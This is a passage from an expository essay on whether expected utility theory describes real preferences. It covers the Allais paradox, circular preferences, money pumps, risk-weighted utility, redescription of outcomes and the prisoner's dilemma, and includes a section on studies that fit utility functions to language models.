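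*Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) cites a 2023 review in which 78% of 143 studies found evidence consistent with this effect. Some of that evidence may come from ordinary mistakes. Suppose everyone maximises expected utility and slightly prefers the 3,000, but people make more mistakes when two options are close in expected utility. The gap is only a quarter as large in the second problem, so they make more mistakes there. If 90% of people choose the 3,000 in the first problem, perhaps only 63% choose it in the second. About 33% would then switch from the 3,000 to the 4,000, and only about 6% the other way, even though nobody's underlying preferences violate the axiom.

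Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by asking people to value gambles instead of choosing between them, and found little sign of the effect on average, though individuals differed a lot. *Robust Testing* questions whether mistakes work in the way I have just described. If each person's utility function instead varied slightly between occasions, and they always maximised its expected value, this randomness alone would not change the share choosing the 3,000.

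So the paradox is real, but there is no single figure for how common it is. It also matters whether people stand by their choices. Leonard Savage made the paradoxical pair of choices himself when Allais tested him, then arranged the prizes in a table, saw that one column was irrelevant, and changed his mind. In a 1974 study, Paul Slovic and Tversky showed students arguments for and against the axiom, and most of those who had violated it kept violating it. But in an experiment that Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck published in 2022, many people said they wanted to follow such axioms, and when their choices conflicted with one, they often revised the choices, treating the violation as a mistake.

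### Going round in circles

People could make the Allais choices and still rank sure outcomes consistently. In 1969 Tversky looked for people whose rankings were inconsistent. His first gamble offered a 7 in 24 chance of $5. In each of the next four, the prize was 25 cents lower and the chance 1 in 24 higher, so the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4. He showed the chances as shaded parts of a circle, so that neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay.

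Tversky expected people to ignore the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and take the one with the larger prize. But between the first gamble and the last, he expected the difference in chances to be obvious and people to take the safer one. Several of his subjects did roughly this over many repetitions. He had picked eight subjects from a group of 18 because they showed signs of this pattern in a first session, so the experiment shows that some people choose this way but doesn't show that they are typical.

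Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober reanalysed his data in 2011, along with data from more than 20 other studies. Tversky had looked at which gamble a person chose more than half the time. But these majorities can form a circle even if the person has a consistent ranking on every occasion. Suppose a man ranks three restaurants differently depending on his mood, and each mood is equally common:

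- hungry: X, Y, Z
- thrifty: Y, Z, X
- sociable: Z, X, Y

He picks X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, each two-thirds of the time. His moods create the same problem as the members of the university committee.

Changes of mood can explain some circular patterns of choice, but not all. No consistent ranking puts X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, so in any one mood he can make at most two of these three choices. The rates at which he makes them can therefore add up to at most 2. If he made each choice 90% of the time, the rates would add up to 2.7, which no mixture of consistent rankings could produce. Regenwetter and colleagues applied tests of this kind and found that the data from many of the studies fitted a mixture of consistent rankings.

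This is consistent with transitivity, but it means the man has a different utility function in each mood. We can still use utility theory to describe his choices on a single evening, but we can't use it to predict his choices on the next one unless we know what mood he will be in.

Some preferences seem to run in a circle even when a person's mood stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. A woman who likes her coffee black can't taste the difference between any two neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them, but she strongly prefers the first cup to the last. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to give every cup the same number as its neighbour, and then the first and last cups would have the same number too.

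This case is a fairly small problem for utility functions, since we can keep the numbers and change the rule. Under the new rule, she prefers one cup to another only if its number is higher by more than some threshold. Duncan Luce studied preferences of this kind in 1956.

Warren Quinn's "self-torturer" is harder to dismiss. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can receive $10,000 for turning it up one setting, which causes no noticeable increase in pain. He can never turn it down. Each step seems worth taking, but at the top he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0. One reply is that some of the steps must make him worse off even though he can't feel the difference at the time. I think this is right as advice about when to stop, but no utility function fits his preferences if he still prefers every next step.

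### When the price disagrees with the choice

In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a conflict between two ordinary ways of asking what someone prefers. One of their bets gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Another gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The average gains were almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94.

Many people choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. Suppose a woman would sell the safer bet for $4 and the riskier one for $6. If these prices express her preferences, she is indifferent between the safer bet and $4, and between the riskier bet and $6. She prefers $6 to $4, so by transitivity she should prefer the riskier bet, but she chose the safer one.

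Of the 173 people in the first experiment, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they chose the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among gamblers playing for real money in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then ran experiments intended to show that the effect would disappear under proper economic conditions, but reported in 1979 that it hadn't.

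The prices may be a bad measure of preference, so reversals don't necessarily mean that preferences are circular. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated the two explanations in 1990 and attributed only about a tenth of the reversals to intransitive preferences. Reversals occurred mainly because people set too high a price on the riskier bet. When naming a price, they seem to start from the $16 and don't lower it enough to account for the low chance of winning.

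But this explanation doesn't settle whether the choice or the price shows her real preference. We could say that the choice does and the price distorts it, but someone else could say that the choice is distorted because people attend too much to the chance of winning when they choose. Utility theory assumes that there is a ranking to discover and that any sensible method will produce the same one.

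### Preferences that don't exist until someone asks

The statistician Andrew Gelman thinks there often isn't such a ranking. Two short posts on his blog, one titled *There is no utility function*, give two reasons for doubting that utility is something "out there" in a person. Her preferences may be incoherent, and they generally don't exist until someone asks for them or she has to decide.

His second reason isn't enough by itself. As a commenter on the blog replies, a person doesn't need to know in advance how she would rank every pair of options. If preferences are dispositions, as Guala thinks, she can have them before anyone asks. Another commenter compares a utility function to a vacuum, which is a useful idea in physics even if nobody has observed a perfect one.

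The two reasons are stronger together. If the woman's preference depends on whether someone asks her to choose or to name a price, then "what she would choose if asked" doesn't determine a single ranking. Gelman similarly suggests that if choices don't reveal consistent preferences, perhaps we shouldn't think of them as revealing preferences at all.

There is also evidence that people can be consistent about values they have just made up. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked business students whether they would buy various products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security numbers, and then asked for the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average, and those in the bottom fifth $16. Yet nearly everyone offered more for the better product of a given kind. Later replications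 found much smaller effects, so we shouldn't conclude that people's valuations are mostly arbitrary. But the study shows why consistent answers in one sitting are weak evidence that people had a ranking beforehand.

Gelman accepts that utility models are often useful, and would mainly like people to call the quantity "value". His criticism applies to confident talk about "Joe's utility function for money", not to the definition of a utility function. Such talk assumes that Joe would give much the same answers if he were asked next week in different words.

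### Preferences with gaps

Sometimes asking people what they prefer doesn't produce a preference either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap in a person's preferences. She may have a ranking that she could discover by thinking harder. She may be able to settle the matter in more than one way, and nothing yet determines which. Or she may be unable to settle it at all, as when she tries to say whether the death of a friend would be worse than the deaths of two acquaintances.

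A gap differs from indifference. If Wedgwood's man were indifferent between the army and the church, an extra $500 for the army career would have made him prefer the army. No single utility function can represent a gap, because giving numbers to the church career and to the army career with and without the $500 would rank all three.

One solution is to use several utility functions at once:

| Career | First function | Second function |
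|---|---|---|
| Army | 1 | 3 |
| Army with $500 more | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Church | 2 | 2 |

We then say that he prefers one option to another only if every function in the set ranks the first higher. Both functions rank the better-paid army career above the other army career, so he prefers it. They rank the church differently, so he has no preference between the church and the army.

Robert Aumann began this line of work in 1962 by dropping completeness from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. He showed that, under suitable conditions, there is still a function that gives a higher expected value to whichever lottery the agent prefers. But a lottery can have a higher expected value without being preferred. If we gave the three careers 1, 1.1 and 2, the numbers would fit the man's one preference, but they wouldn't show that the church's higher number doesn't reflect a preference. Juan Dubra, Fabio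 Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that a set of functions can represent the preferences exactly, including the gaps, if the other axioms hold in a suitable form.

The drawback is that the theory no longer always determines what to choose. It rules out taking the worse-paid army career when the better-paid one is available, but it doesn't settle the choice between the army and the church. The man could also end up worse off. If he has the better-paid army career, he might swap it for the church, which he doesn't find worse, and then swap the church for the worse-paid army career, which he doesn't find worse than the church. To avoid this, he has to remember what he has given up and refuse anything worse than that, so his choices will depend on his past as well as his preferences.

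### Paying to keep what you have

Even if psychologists are right that many people have circular preferences, those people may be making a mistake, as economists argue. The money pump argument is meant to show that they are. In the usual version, a stamp collector prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She pays 10 cents for each of three swaps and ends up with the stamp she started with, 30 cents poorer.

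*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that the usual version works only if she never looks ahead. Suppose she has stamp A and knows that the dealer will offer her C, then B, then A. She can work backwards:

1. At the last offer she would be holding B, and she would swap it for A.
2. So if she accepts B at the second offer, she will end up with A. She prefers C to A, so she will keep C.
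3. So if she accepts C at the first offer, she will end up with C. She prefers it to A, so she accepts.

She pays 10 cents once and goes home with a stamp she likes better. The dealer hasn't exploited her.

He can do better by asking for the money first. She still has A, and he tells her his whole plan. Today she can pay one cent to end their dealings and keep A. If she doesn't pay, tomorrow he will offer her B for A. If she accepts, he will make no more offers. If she refuses, he will make a final offer of C for A on the third day.

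On the third day she would accept C, because she prefers it to A. So if she refuses B tomorrow, she will end up with C. She prefers B to C, so she would accept B tomorrow. If she doesn't pay today, she will therefore end up with B. She prefers A to B by more than a cent, so she pays to keep A, a stamp she already owned and could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

The pump doesn't require the agent to care about money. It requires only a slightly worse version of A that she still prefers to B. A monk might not count giving up a thousand dollars as a loss, but the dealer could ask instead for a little of anything the monk wants, such as a minute of sleep, or ask to put a faint crease in the stamp. If every loss the agent would notice is too large to be worth a swap, the pump doesn't work on her.

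A better objection is that she could decide today to refuse every offer, stick to it, and keep A without paying anything. But she would then have to turn down C on the third day, although she prefers it to A. She avoids paying by ignoring one of her preferences, which is roughly what the argument was meant to show she should do.

The pump shows that she can't safely act on all of her circular preferences, though they may never cost her anything, since she may never meet such a dealer. Donald Davidson thought we couldn't make sense of "preferred to" if it weren't transitive, just as we wouldn't know what it meant to measure length if "longer than" weren't transitive. That seems too strong for Tversky's subjects, whose individual choices between two gambles are easy enough to understand.

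### Caring about the spread

According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, almost every violation of the axioms can lead someone to choose a strategy that is worse for her than another she could have chosen. This is true of the Allais choices too. But the philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that they can still be rational.

Expected utility theory already allows people to be cautious about money, because each extra pound may be worth less to them. Buchak thinks people can also be cautious in another way. Two people might agree about how good and how likely each prize is but disagree about the gamble, because one cares more about the worst that could happen and the other about the average. These are features of the gamble as a whole, which expected utility can't capture because it values each possible outcome separately and then adds up the results.

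Buchak's alternative starts with the worst outcome and adds the possible improvements one at a time. For outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, ordered from worst to best, the value of a gamble is

u(x₁) + r(p₂)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃)·[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …,

where p₂ is the probability of getting at least x₂, and p₃ of getting at least x₃. The function r describes the person's attitude to risk. It never decreases, and it gives 0 for a probability of 0 and 1 for a probability of 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², unlikely improvements count for much less. A 50% chance of an improvement then gets a weight of only 0.25.

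Suppose a woman's utility is simply the number of pounds she wins, so that every pound is worth the same to her, and r(p) = p². Gamble 2B pays at least 1,000 with a probability of 0.99 and 1,200 with a probability of 0.19. Its value to her is

0 + 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.19² × 200 = 980.10 + 7.22 = 987.32.

| Gamble | Expected payoff | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | 200 | 40.00 |
| 1B | 228 | 43.32 |
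| 2A | 1,000 | 1,000.00 |
| 2B | 1,028 | 987.32 |

She chooses 1B and 2A, the pair that no expected-utility function over money could produce. She does so because she gives extra weight to how badly things could go. She understands the odds, and she need not expect to feel regret if she draws the blue ball. Buchak argues that it is up to each of us how to weigh the worst case against the average, just as it is up to us what to want.

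The main reply is that this woman will sometimes pay to stop herself from choosing freely. Suppose she faces the second problem but can wait to choose until she learns whether the ball is red. If it is red, she gets 1,000 either way. If it isn't, she must choose between 1,000 for certain and a 95% chance of 1,200. By her formula, the gamble is now worth 0.95² × 1,200 = 1,083, so she will take it.

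But before the draw, that plan amounts to gamble 2B, which she values at only 987.32. If someone offers to lock her into the safe option for 12 pounds, she will accept, because she would then have 988 for certain. She could have had 1,000 for certain by taking the safe option when the time came. Someone who maximises expected utility never has this problem, because learning that the ball isn't red doesn't change which option they prefer.

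Buchak's defenders can say that the woman should make a plan and keep to it, or that paying to bind oneself is sometimes sensible, as when a dieter pays someone to lock up the biscuits. The comparison with the dieter is weak, because his craving will change what he wants, whereas the woman has only learned a fact about the ball. Still, the reply shows that her attitude leaves her worse off in certain sequences of choices, and showing that she is irrational when she chooses only once takes a further argument.

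Repeated bets make it easier to see how much the woman gives up by being cautious. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* discusses a bet that costs 40p and pays £1 if a fair coin lands heads. She values a single bet at −40p + 0.25 × £1 = −15p, so she refuses it. A thousand of these bets would almost certainly win her close to £100, and she would value the whole package at about £91. But if she is offered the bets one at a time and judges each by itself, she will refuse them all. This is a good reason for her to be less cautious about small bets that come up often. It is little reason to be less cautious in a choice like Mara's, because people don't choose careers often enough for the results to average out.

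### Fitting a utility function to a language model

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues fitted utility functions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 models to answer "A" or "B" to show which of two outcomes they would prefer. They then estimated an average utility and a random variation for each outcome. The utility functions fit larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, with the first outcome preferred to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

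Some of this structure depends on how the question is asked. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above others. When *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) improved outcomes in seven steps and compared each version with a fixed alternative. A better version should never win less often than a worse one. On average, only 59.5% of the sequences passed this test, though a single small dip was enough to fail it.

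In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found that a mixture of rankings often predicted seven models' answers better than one noisy ranking did. But their test for a single ranking assumes equal noise for every outcome, unlike Mazeika and colleagues' method.

Utilities that closely fit a model's answers to a questionnaire may not predict its behavior elsewhere. In Zhou and Ackerman's *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of models' new choices. But when a prompt promised a high-utility outcome for the best essay or translation, judges preferred the resulting work to work done for a low-utility outcome only 51.2% of the time. When the models were told to try hard, their work won 76.8% of comparisons.

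A utility function that fits well therefore describes a model's answers to a certain kind of question. It doesn't recover the reward that developers used in training, which Mazeika and colleagues distinguish from a model's values. A good fit also isn't evidence that the model feels pleasure. Williams (2026) points out in *Do bots feel bad?* that even consistent answers about which conversation made a model "more happy" could come from preferences, judgements of value or role-play.

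## Whether a theory that allows any goal says anything

No utility function over sums of money fits the Allais choices. But people care about more than their winnings, and an outcome can include anything an agent cares about. That freedom also lets utility theory account for responders who turn down 2 dollars and people who refuse the experience machine, so a critic may wonder whether any choice could count against the theory.

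A critic can describe any behaviour as maximising utility by supposing that the person's only goal was to do exactly what she did. Her actual behaviour gets a utility of 1 and everything else gets 0, so she has maximised her utility. The same method works for saints, gamblers and people who bang their heads against walls. The claim that people maximise money is false, but a shopkeeper could at least use it to guess what his customers will do. By contrast, the claim that people maximise utility seems to escape refutation only because no behaviour could refute it.

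Piper argues in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that if utility is a goal that every agent always has, it is an empty goal, whether we define it by conscious feelings, psychoanalysis or behaviour. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, quote Amos Tversky's 1975 warning that if theorists can interpret consequences however they like, the theory becomes empty both as an account of what people do and as a standard for what they should do. For example, anyone with circular preferences could redescribe them as non-circular.

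Even defenders of the broad view accept that any behaviour fits some utility function. Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, thinks the theory should allow this, because an agent whose only goal was to behave in a certain way would achieve it by behaving that way.

### Cake and mugs

Sen describes a diner who chooses a slice of cake before someone else does. He takes the medium slice when there is a small, a medium and a large one, but takes the small slice when there is only a small and a medium one. If his utility depends only on which slice he gets, the first choice requires the medium slice to have more utility than the small one, and the second requires the opposite.

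The diner wants cake, but out of politeness he doesn't want to take the largest slice on offer. Suppose the slices weigh 60, 90 and 120 grams, and his utility is the weight of his slice in grams, minus 50 if it is the largest.

| Slice | Utility with two slices on offer | Utility with three on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 | 60 |
| Medium | 90 − 50 = 40 | 90 |
| Large | | 120 − 50 = 70 |

One utility function now fits both choices and predicts others he hasn't made yet. If his host adds a fourth slice of 150 grams, he should take the 120-gram one. If he has to choose between the medium slice and a 30-gram sliver, he should take the medium, even though it is the larger of the two. The critic's recipe would give him the goal of taking the medium slice from these three and the small slice from these two, which implies nothing about any other set of slices.

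*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a similar example. Emily can't decide between a red mug and a blue one, and picks the red one more or less at random. Someone then offers her £1 to swap it for the blue mug, and she refuses. If she cares only about mugs and money, this is a mistake, because she found the mugs equally good, so the blue mug and £1 are better than the red mug. But she may dislike giving up things she owns. Some psychologists think people feel such a swap as a loss, and others think people treat their possessions as part of who they are. On either explanation, getting the blue mug by giving up the red one is a different outcome from buying the blue mug in the first place.

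We can test this explanation too. If it is right, Emily would have been just as reluctant to swap had she happened to pick the blue mug, and a large enough payment would change her mind.

### Disappointment in the Allais choices

In the urn version of the Allais choices, someone who chose 1B or 2B wins nothing if a blue ball is drawn. She probably won't be very upset if she chose 1B, which gave her an 81% chance of winning nothing, but 2B gave her a 99% chance of at least 1,000 pounds. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* therefore treats these as two different outcomes, winning nothing with a little frustration and winning nothing with a lot.

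Suppose that a woman's utility is otherwise the number of pounds she wins, that she ignores mild frustration, and that winning nothing after choosing 2B has a utility of −3,000. Then 1A is worth 200 and 1B is worth 228, as before. Gamble 2A is worth 1,000, and 2B is worth

0.80 × 1,000 + 0.19 × 1,200 + 0.01 × (−3,000) = 998.

So she maximises expected utility by choosing 1B and 2A. But this explanation works only if her disappointment is as bad as losing more than 2,800 pounds. A milder disappointment could be enough if extra money mattered less to her. If she would pay only 50 pounds to avoid the feeling, though, we should look for another explanation.

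Disappointment can't explain every such case. The woman might make the same choices if the draw took place after her death and the money went to her children, who would never hear about the gamble. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that she may care about the risk itself. If so, winning nothing with 2B would mean winning nothing after taking a risk she could have avoided. That isn't true of 1B, because 1A is risky too.

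Baccelli and Mongin object that such redescriptions are too easy until someone develops them into a general theory. They try to do this with regret, and it fails. A person who feels regret compares her prize with what the other gamble would have paid on the same ball. In both urn problems, the other gamble would have paid 200 more if she chose A and drew green, 1,000 more if she chose B and drew blue, and the same if she drew red. Her possible regrets are identical in the two problems, so they can't explain why she switches from B to A.

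Disappointment does better, because it comes from comparing a prize with what the same gamble would have paid on other balls. But drawing a blue ball is then worse when the red balls pay well, and the independence axiom, applied to sums of money, rules out that effect. If we count disappointment as part of the outcome, she no longer breaks the axiom, but only because the two problems no longer share the outcomes needed for it to apply. Baccelli and Mongin want a defence in which the axiom requires the Allais choices, and they show that neither feeling provides one.

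They are right that redescription is a poor way to defend the axiom. But a theory of disappointment isn't empty, whether or not we call it a version of expected utility theory. It implies, for example, that people should be more upset at winning nothing when they had better odds.

### Which differences count?

Broome worried about where redescription would end. In his example, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go climbing. If we count staying at home as two outcomes, his circle becomes a ranking, from best to worst:

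1. home, without being a coward
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home, as a coward

This seems a fair description of Maurice, but the same method works for people whose preferences have no such justification. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, imagines Herb, an investor whose only aim is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault shares, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. We can remove this circle by treating "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as different outcomes. Since we can do this to any circle, transitivity would not rule out any preferences.

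Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. He also puts this another way, in which we may describe the two Fiat outcomes separately, but Herb must be indifferent between them because a share pays the same whatever he turned down to get it. But cowardice may give Maurice a good reason to prefer one kind of staying at home to the other.

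Broome aimed this argument at followers of David Hume, who thought that no preference is contrary to reason. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome distinguishes extreme Humeans, who hold only this view, from moderate ones, who add that some combinations of preferences are irrational. Most decision theorists are moderates. If Broome is right, they can criticise Herb's circular preferences only by also requiring him to be indifferent between some options, which a Humean can't accept.

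It is hard to say which differences justify treating two outcomes as separate. In Filipović's version of the example, Maurice would spend his day at home watching a documentary about mountains and would feel silly for turning down real ones. To decide whether that feeling justifies counting a separate outcome, we would already have to know whether it is rational for Maurice to care about it.

Schwarz has a better objection. Someone might prefer one thing to another although reason requires her to be indifferent, and pay to get the one she prefers. By Broome's first rule, her utility function must give both things the same utility, so she has wasted her money and failed to maximise utility. But she did what would get her what she wanted, so any mistake she made was in her preference.

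Philip Pettit and James Dreier looked for the answer in the agent's own concerns. Mamou (2018) explains in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* that Pettit thought people want things for their properties. If John goes to the cinema tonight, he will have an evening out, which he wants, and disappoint his mother, which he doesn't. Decision theorists start from attitudes to whole outcomes, so Pettit thought they had to rely on everyday psychology to decide which outcomes were the same. Buchak takes from Pettit's work the rule that two outcomes are different if and only if they differ in some property that the agent wants or wants to avoid.

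Dreier would ask Maurice whether he cares what he is turning down. If Maurice hadn't noticed that his preferences formed a circle, or had noticed but didn't care about the alternatives, his preferences would be irrational, and no theorist could excuse him by inventing a fear of cowardice. Baccelli and Mongin think this is the best of the proposed rules, but they point out that it is often hard to apply. Although a diner can tell us that he was being polite, few people could tell us whether they think of winning nothing in the Allais choices as one outcome or two.

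These rules allow more than Broome's does. If Herb really hates owning Fiat shares after turning down Volkswagen, the rules count his two Fiat outcomes as different, so his preferences are consistent. That seems acceptable, but it means he doesn't want only a high return. An investor who did want only that would be making a mistake if his preferences were circular, because they could cost him money, as the stamp collector's did.

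### Options that could never occur

Broome saw a further difficulty, which is that transitivity can require a preference between options that nobody could ever choose between. Maurice prefers staying at home, when that isn't cowardly, to visiting Rome, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering. By transitivity, he should also prefer staying at home without being a coward to mountaineering. But he can never face that choice, because if he could go mountaineering, staying at home would be cowardly. Similarly, nobody can offer the diner a choice between the medium slice as the largest on the plate and the same slice as the second largest.

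A utility function has to rank these pairs anyway, because it gives every outcome a number. Broome concluded that moderate Humeans must accept that "rationality does not constrain practical preferences", meaning preferences between options that someone could choose. On their view, transitivity would still apply to preferences about the impossible choices, but nobody could act on those preferences.

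Dreier replied that people can have preferences about choices they will never face. Maurice can imagine that staying at home weren't cowardly and ask himself whether he would still rather climb. If he would, his preferences are circular even on the finer description. Filipović notes that Savage's theory set a precedent by including acts that lead to the same outcome whatever happens, which real acts hardly ever do. But Filipović points out that Herb could easily pass Dreier's test by saying that he likes Fiat-when-the-alternative-is-Renault better than Volkswagen. Mamou adds that in a complicated decision, an agent would have to check many imaginary comparisons before she knew whether she was rational.

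Dreier's reply helps the desire view more than the choice view. Someone who holds the desire view can ask Maurice what he wants in the imaginary case. But if a utility function only summarises what people choose, an imaginary case offers nothing to summarise, except perhaps what Maurice says he would do.

Finely described outcomes also cause trouble for von Neumann and Morgenstern's method. The economist Mark Machina imagined a mother who has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would rather hold a lottery, such as a coin toss, than simply give the treat to either child, because that is fairer. To represent her preferences, we have to include fairness in the outcomes, so one of them becomes "Ben gets the treat without a lottery". We would normally measure its utility by offering her a lottery between outcomes such as this one and "Abbie gets the treat without a lottery", but no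 lottery can produce either outcome.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* accepts this as a drawback of letting agents care about anything. It rules out a popular way of defining utility and a popular argument for maximising its expected value. Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey found a way round the problem in the 1960s. They would consider the mother's attitude to the news that one of the children will get the treat directly, without a lottery, when the news doesn't say which child. If she thinks each child equally likely, that news has a utility halfway between the utilities of the two outcomes. The news describes nothing impossible, but it is even further from anything she could choose.

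### Fixing the outcomes first

Economists usually avoid this problem by deciding what the outcomes are before they look at anyone's choices. In the theory of consumer demand, an outcome is a bundle of goods, so the diner and Emily violate the theory. This narrow definition is a poor way to describe polite diners, but, as Schwarz explains, it lets economists derive laws about how people respond to prices, and it may be close enough to the truth about most shopping. Philosophers who let utility include everything want a general account of how people should pursue their goals, whatever these are, and don't expect it to predict anything by itself.

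Schwarz concludes that the two groups mostly disagree about words. I agree with him about the theories, but the ambiguity is still dangerous because someone can defend "people maximise utility" in the broad sense, which no behaviour could refute, and then use it in the narrow sense to predict that Emily will swap her mug.

Mamou thinks everyone, including philosophers, has to fix the outcomes before calling someone's preferences inconsistent. We must assume that our description of the outcomes includes everything relevant to that person's choice. Maurice can claim this for the description with three outcomes or for the one with four, but not for both. Filipović answers that Herb would just choose the one with four, so we still need a reason to prefer the one with three. He suggests that we stop dividing outcomes more finely and accept that rationality requires transitivity in some kinds of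 decision but not in others.

### A prisoner's dilemma for cash

Game theorists have long had the same argument. Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Suppose two strangers each decide whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one player's prize, with the other player's in brackets.

| Her choice | The other cooperates | The other defects |
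|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $6 ($6) | $0 ($10) |
| Defect | $10 ($0) | $2 ($2) |

A player gets more money by defecting, whatever the other player does. Yet many people cooperate in experiments with cash prizes. In a 1995 review of experiments on dilemmas of this kind, David Sally found that people cooperated a little under half the time on average.

This refutes the claim that people care only about their own winnings. It doesn't refute game theory, because game theorists define the prisoner's dilemma by the players' utilities, which may differ from their cash prizes. Suppose the woman maximises the sum of the two prizes, as some of Andreoni and Miller's subjects did. Cooperating then has a utility of 12 if the other player cooperates and 10 if the other player defects, while defecting has a utility of 10 or 4, so she should always cooperate. If her utility is instead the smaller of the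 two prizes, cooperating gives 6 or 0 and defecting gives 0 or 2, so she should cooperate if she thinks there is more than a one in four chance that the other player will. In both cases the cash prizes form a prisoner's dilemma but her utilities don't.

Ken Binmore, who defends the choice view, goes further. For him, assigning defection the higher utility for a player when the other cooperates just means that she would defect if she knew he was going to cooperate. The same applies if she knew he was going to defect. So rational players in a real prisoner's dilemma defect by definition. Binmore accepts that this makes the theory a tautology, and thinks it is meant to be one. He sees it as a way to work out what follows from the players' preferences, and leaves it to others to find out what those preferences are.

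The usual complaint is that experiments can't test a theory that allows any goal. In *Testing Game Theory* (2004), Jörgen Weibull argued that experimenters who claim to have refuted game theory have usually done so prematurely, because they haven't established their subjects' preferences. To test the theory, they would have to identify those preferences separately from how the subjects play. This may be very difficult, since a person's preferences can depend on the game itself, including who her partner is and what she thinks he intends. If experimenters can always blame a surprising result on unknown preferences, no result will count against the theory.

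But Binmore's tautology has a testable step. The woman has to choose without knowing what the other player will do. Even if she would defect whether she learned that he had cooperated or that he had defected, concluding that she will defect when she doesn't know requires a further assumption. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tested that assumption in 1992. Their students cooperated 3% of the time when told that the other player had defected, 16% of the time when told that he had cooperated, and 37% of the time when told nothing. The first two figures add up to 19%, so at least 18% of the time, students cooperated in ignorance although they would have defected whatever they had learned.

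A theorist could say that these students valued giving a stranger the benefit of the doubt. That is a reasonable guess, but the theorist would then have to look for the same motive in other games.

### What has to stay fixed

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to a given set of outcomes and an agent's preferences over lotteries between them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, logicians also assume that a preference relation ranges over a specified set of alternatives. The theorem doesn't determine what belongs in the set or guarantee that the agent will have the same preferences next week. To predict anything, a theorist has to add assumptions about both, which can be false.

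A theorist who fixes the outcomes in advance is partly deciding what to study, but is also making an empirical assumption that whatever is left out makes no difference to the agent. Andreoni and Miller, for example, assumed that their subjects cared about their own points and their partners' points, and not about which problem came first.

The assumption that preferences are stable is also empirical. *The Domain and Interpretation of Utility Functions* (Le Menestrel and Van Wassenhove, 2001) divides it into two parts. Suppose a man is indifferent between a pear and an orange and chooses the pear over an apple, but then chooses the apple over the orange. Perhaps the orange wasn't the same thing to him in both comparisons, in which case we should list it as two outcomes. Or perhaps it was the same, but he treated it differently depending on what it was compared with. The paper likens this second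 possibility to a pair of scales hidden in a box, with arms of unequal length, which can tip toward the lighter object even though each object has a definite mass.

If the assumptions hold, utilities fitted to some choices should predict others. This is a much harder test than fitting the first set, because the critic's recipe can't pass it. Andreoni and Miller's functions, fitted to how people divided tokens, predicted behavior in the prisoner's dilemma reasonably well. Zhou and Ackerman found that utilities fitted to language models' questionnaire answers predicted effort poorly.

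Predictions also require evidence about goals that doesn't come from the choice itself, and we often have it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of players in the world chess tournament. They want to win, and they know where the pieces are. If one of them leaves her queen undefended and gains nothing from it, she has almost certainly made a mistake. If we supposed instead that she wanted to lose the queen, we would expect her to give it away in other games too.

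The same goes for Mara. One theorist thinks she took job C to be near her father, and another thinks she likes the town. A utility function of either kind fits her choice. Now suppose her father moves to the town where job B is, and that job is still open to her. If the first theorist is right, we should expect her to take it, since it pays better and she would enjoy it more. If she stays where she is, the first theorist must explain why, even though some utility function will still fit everything she has done.
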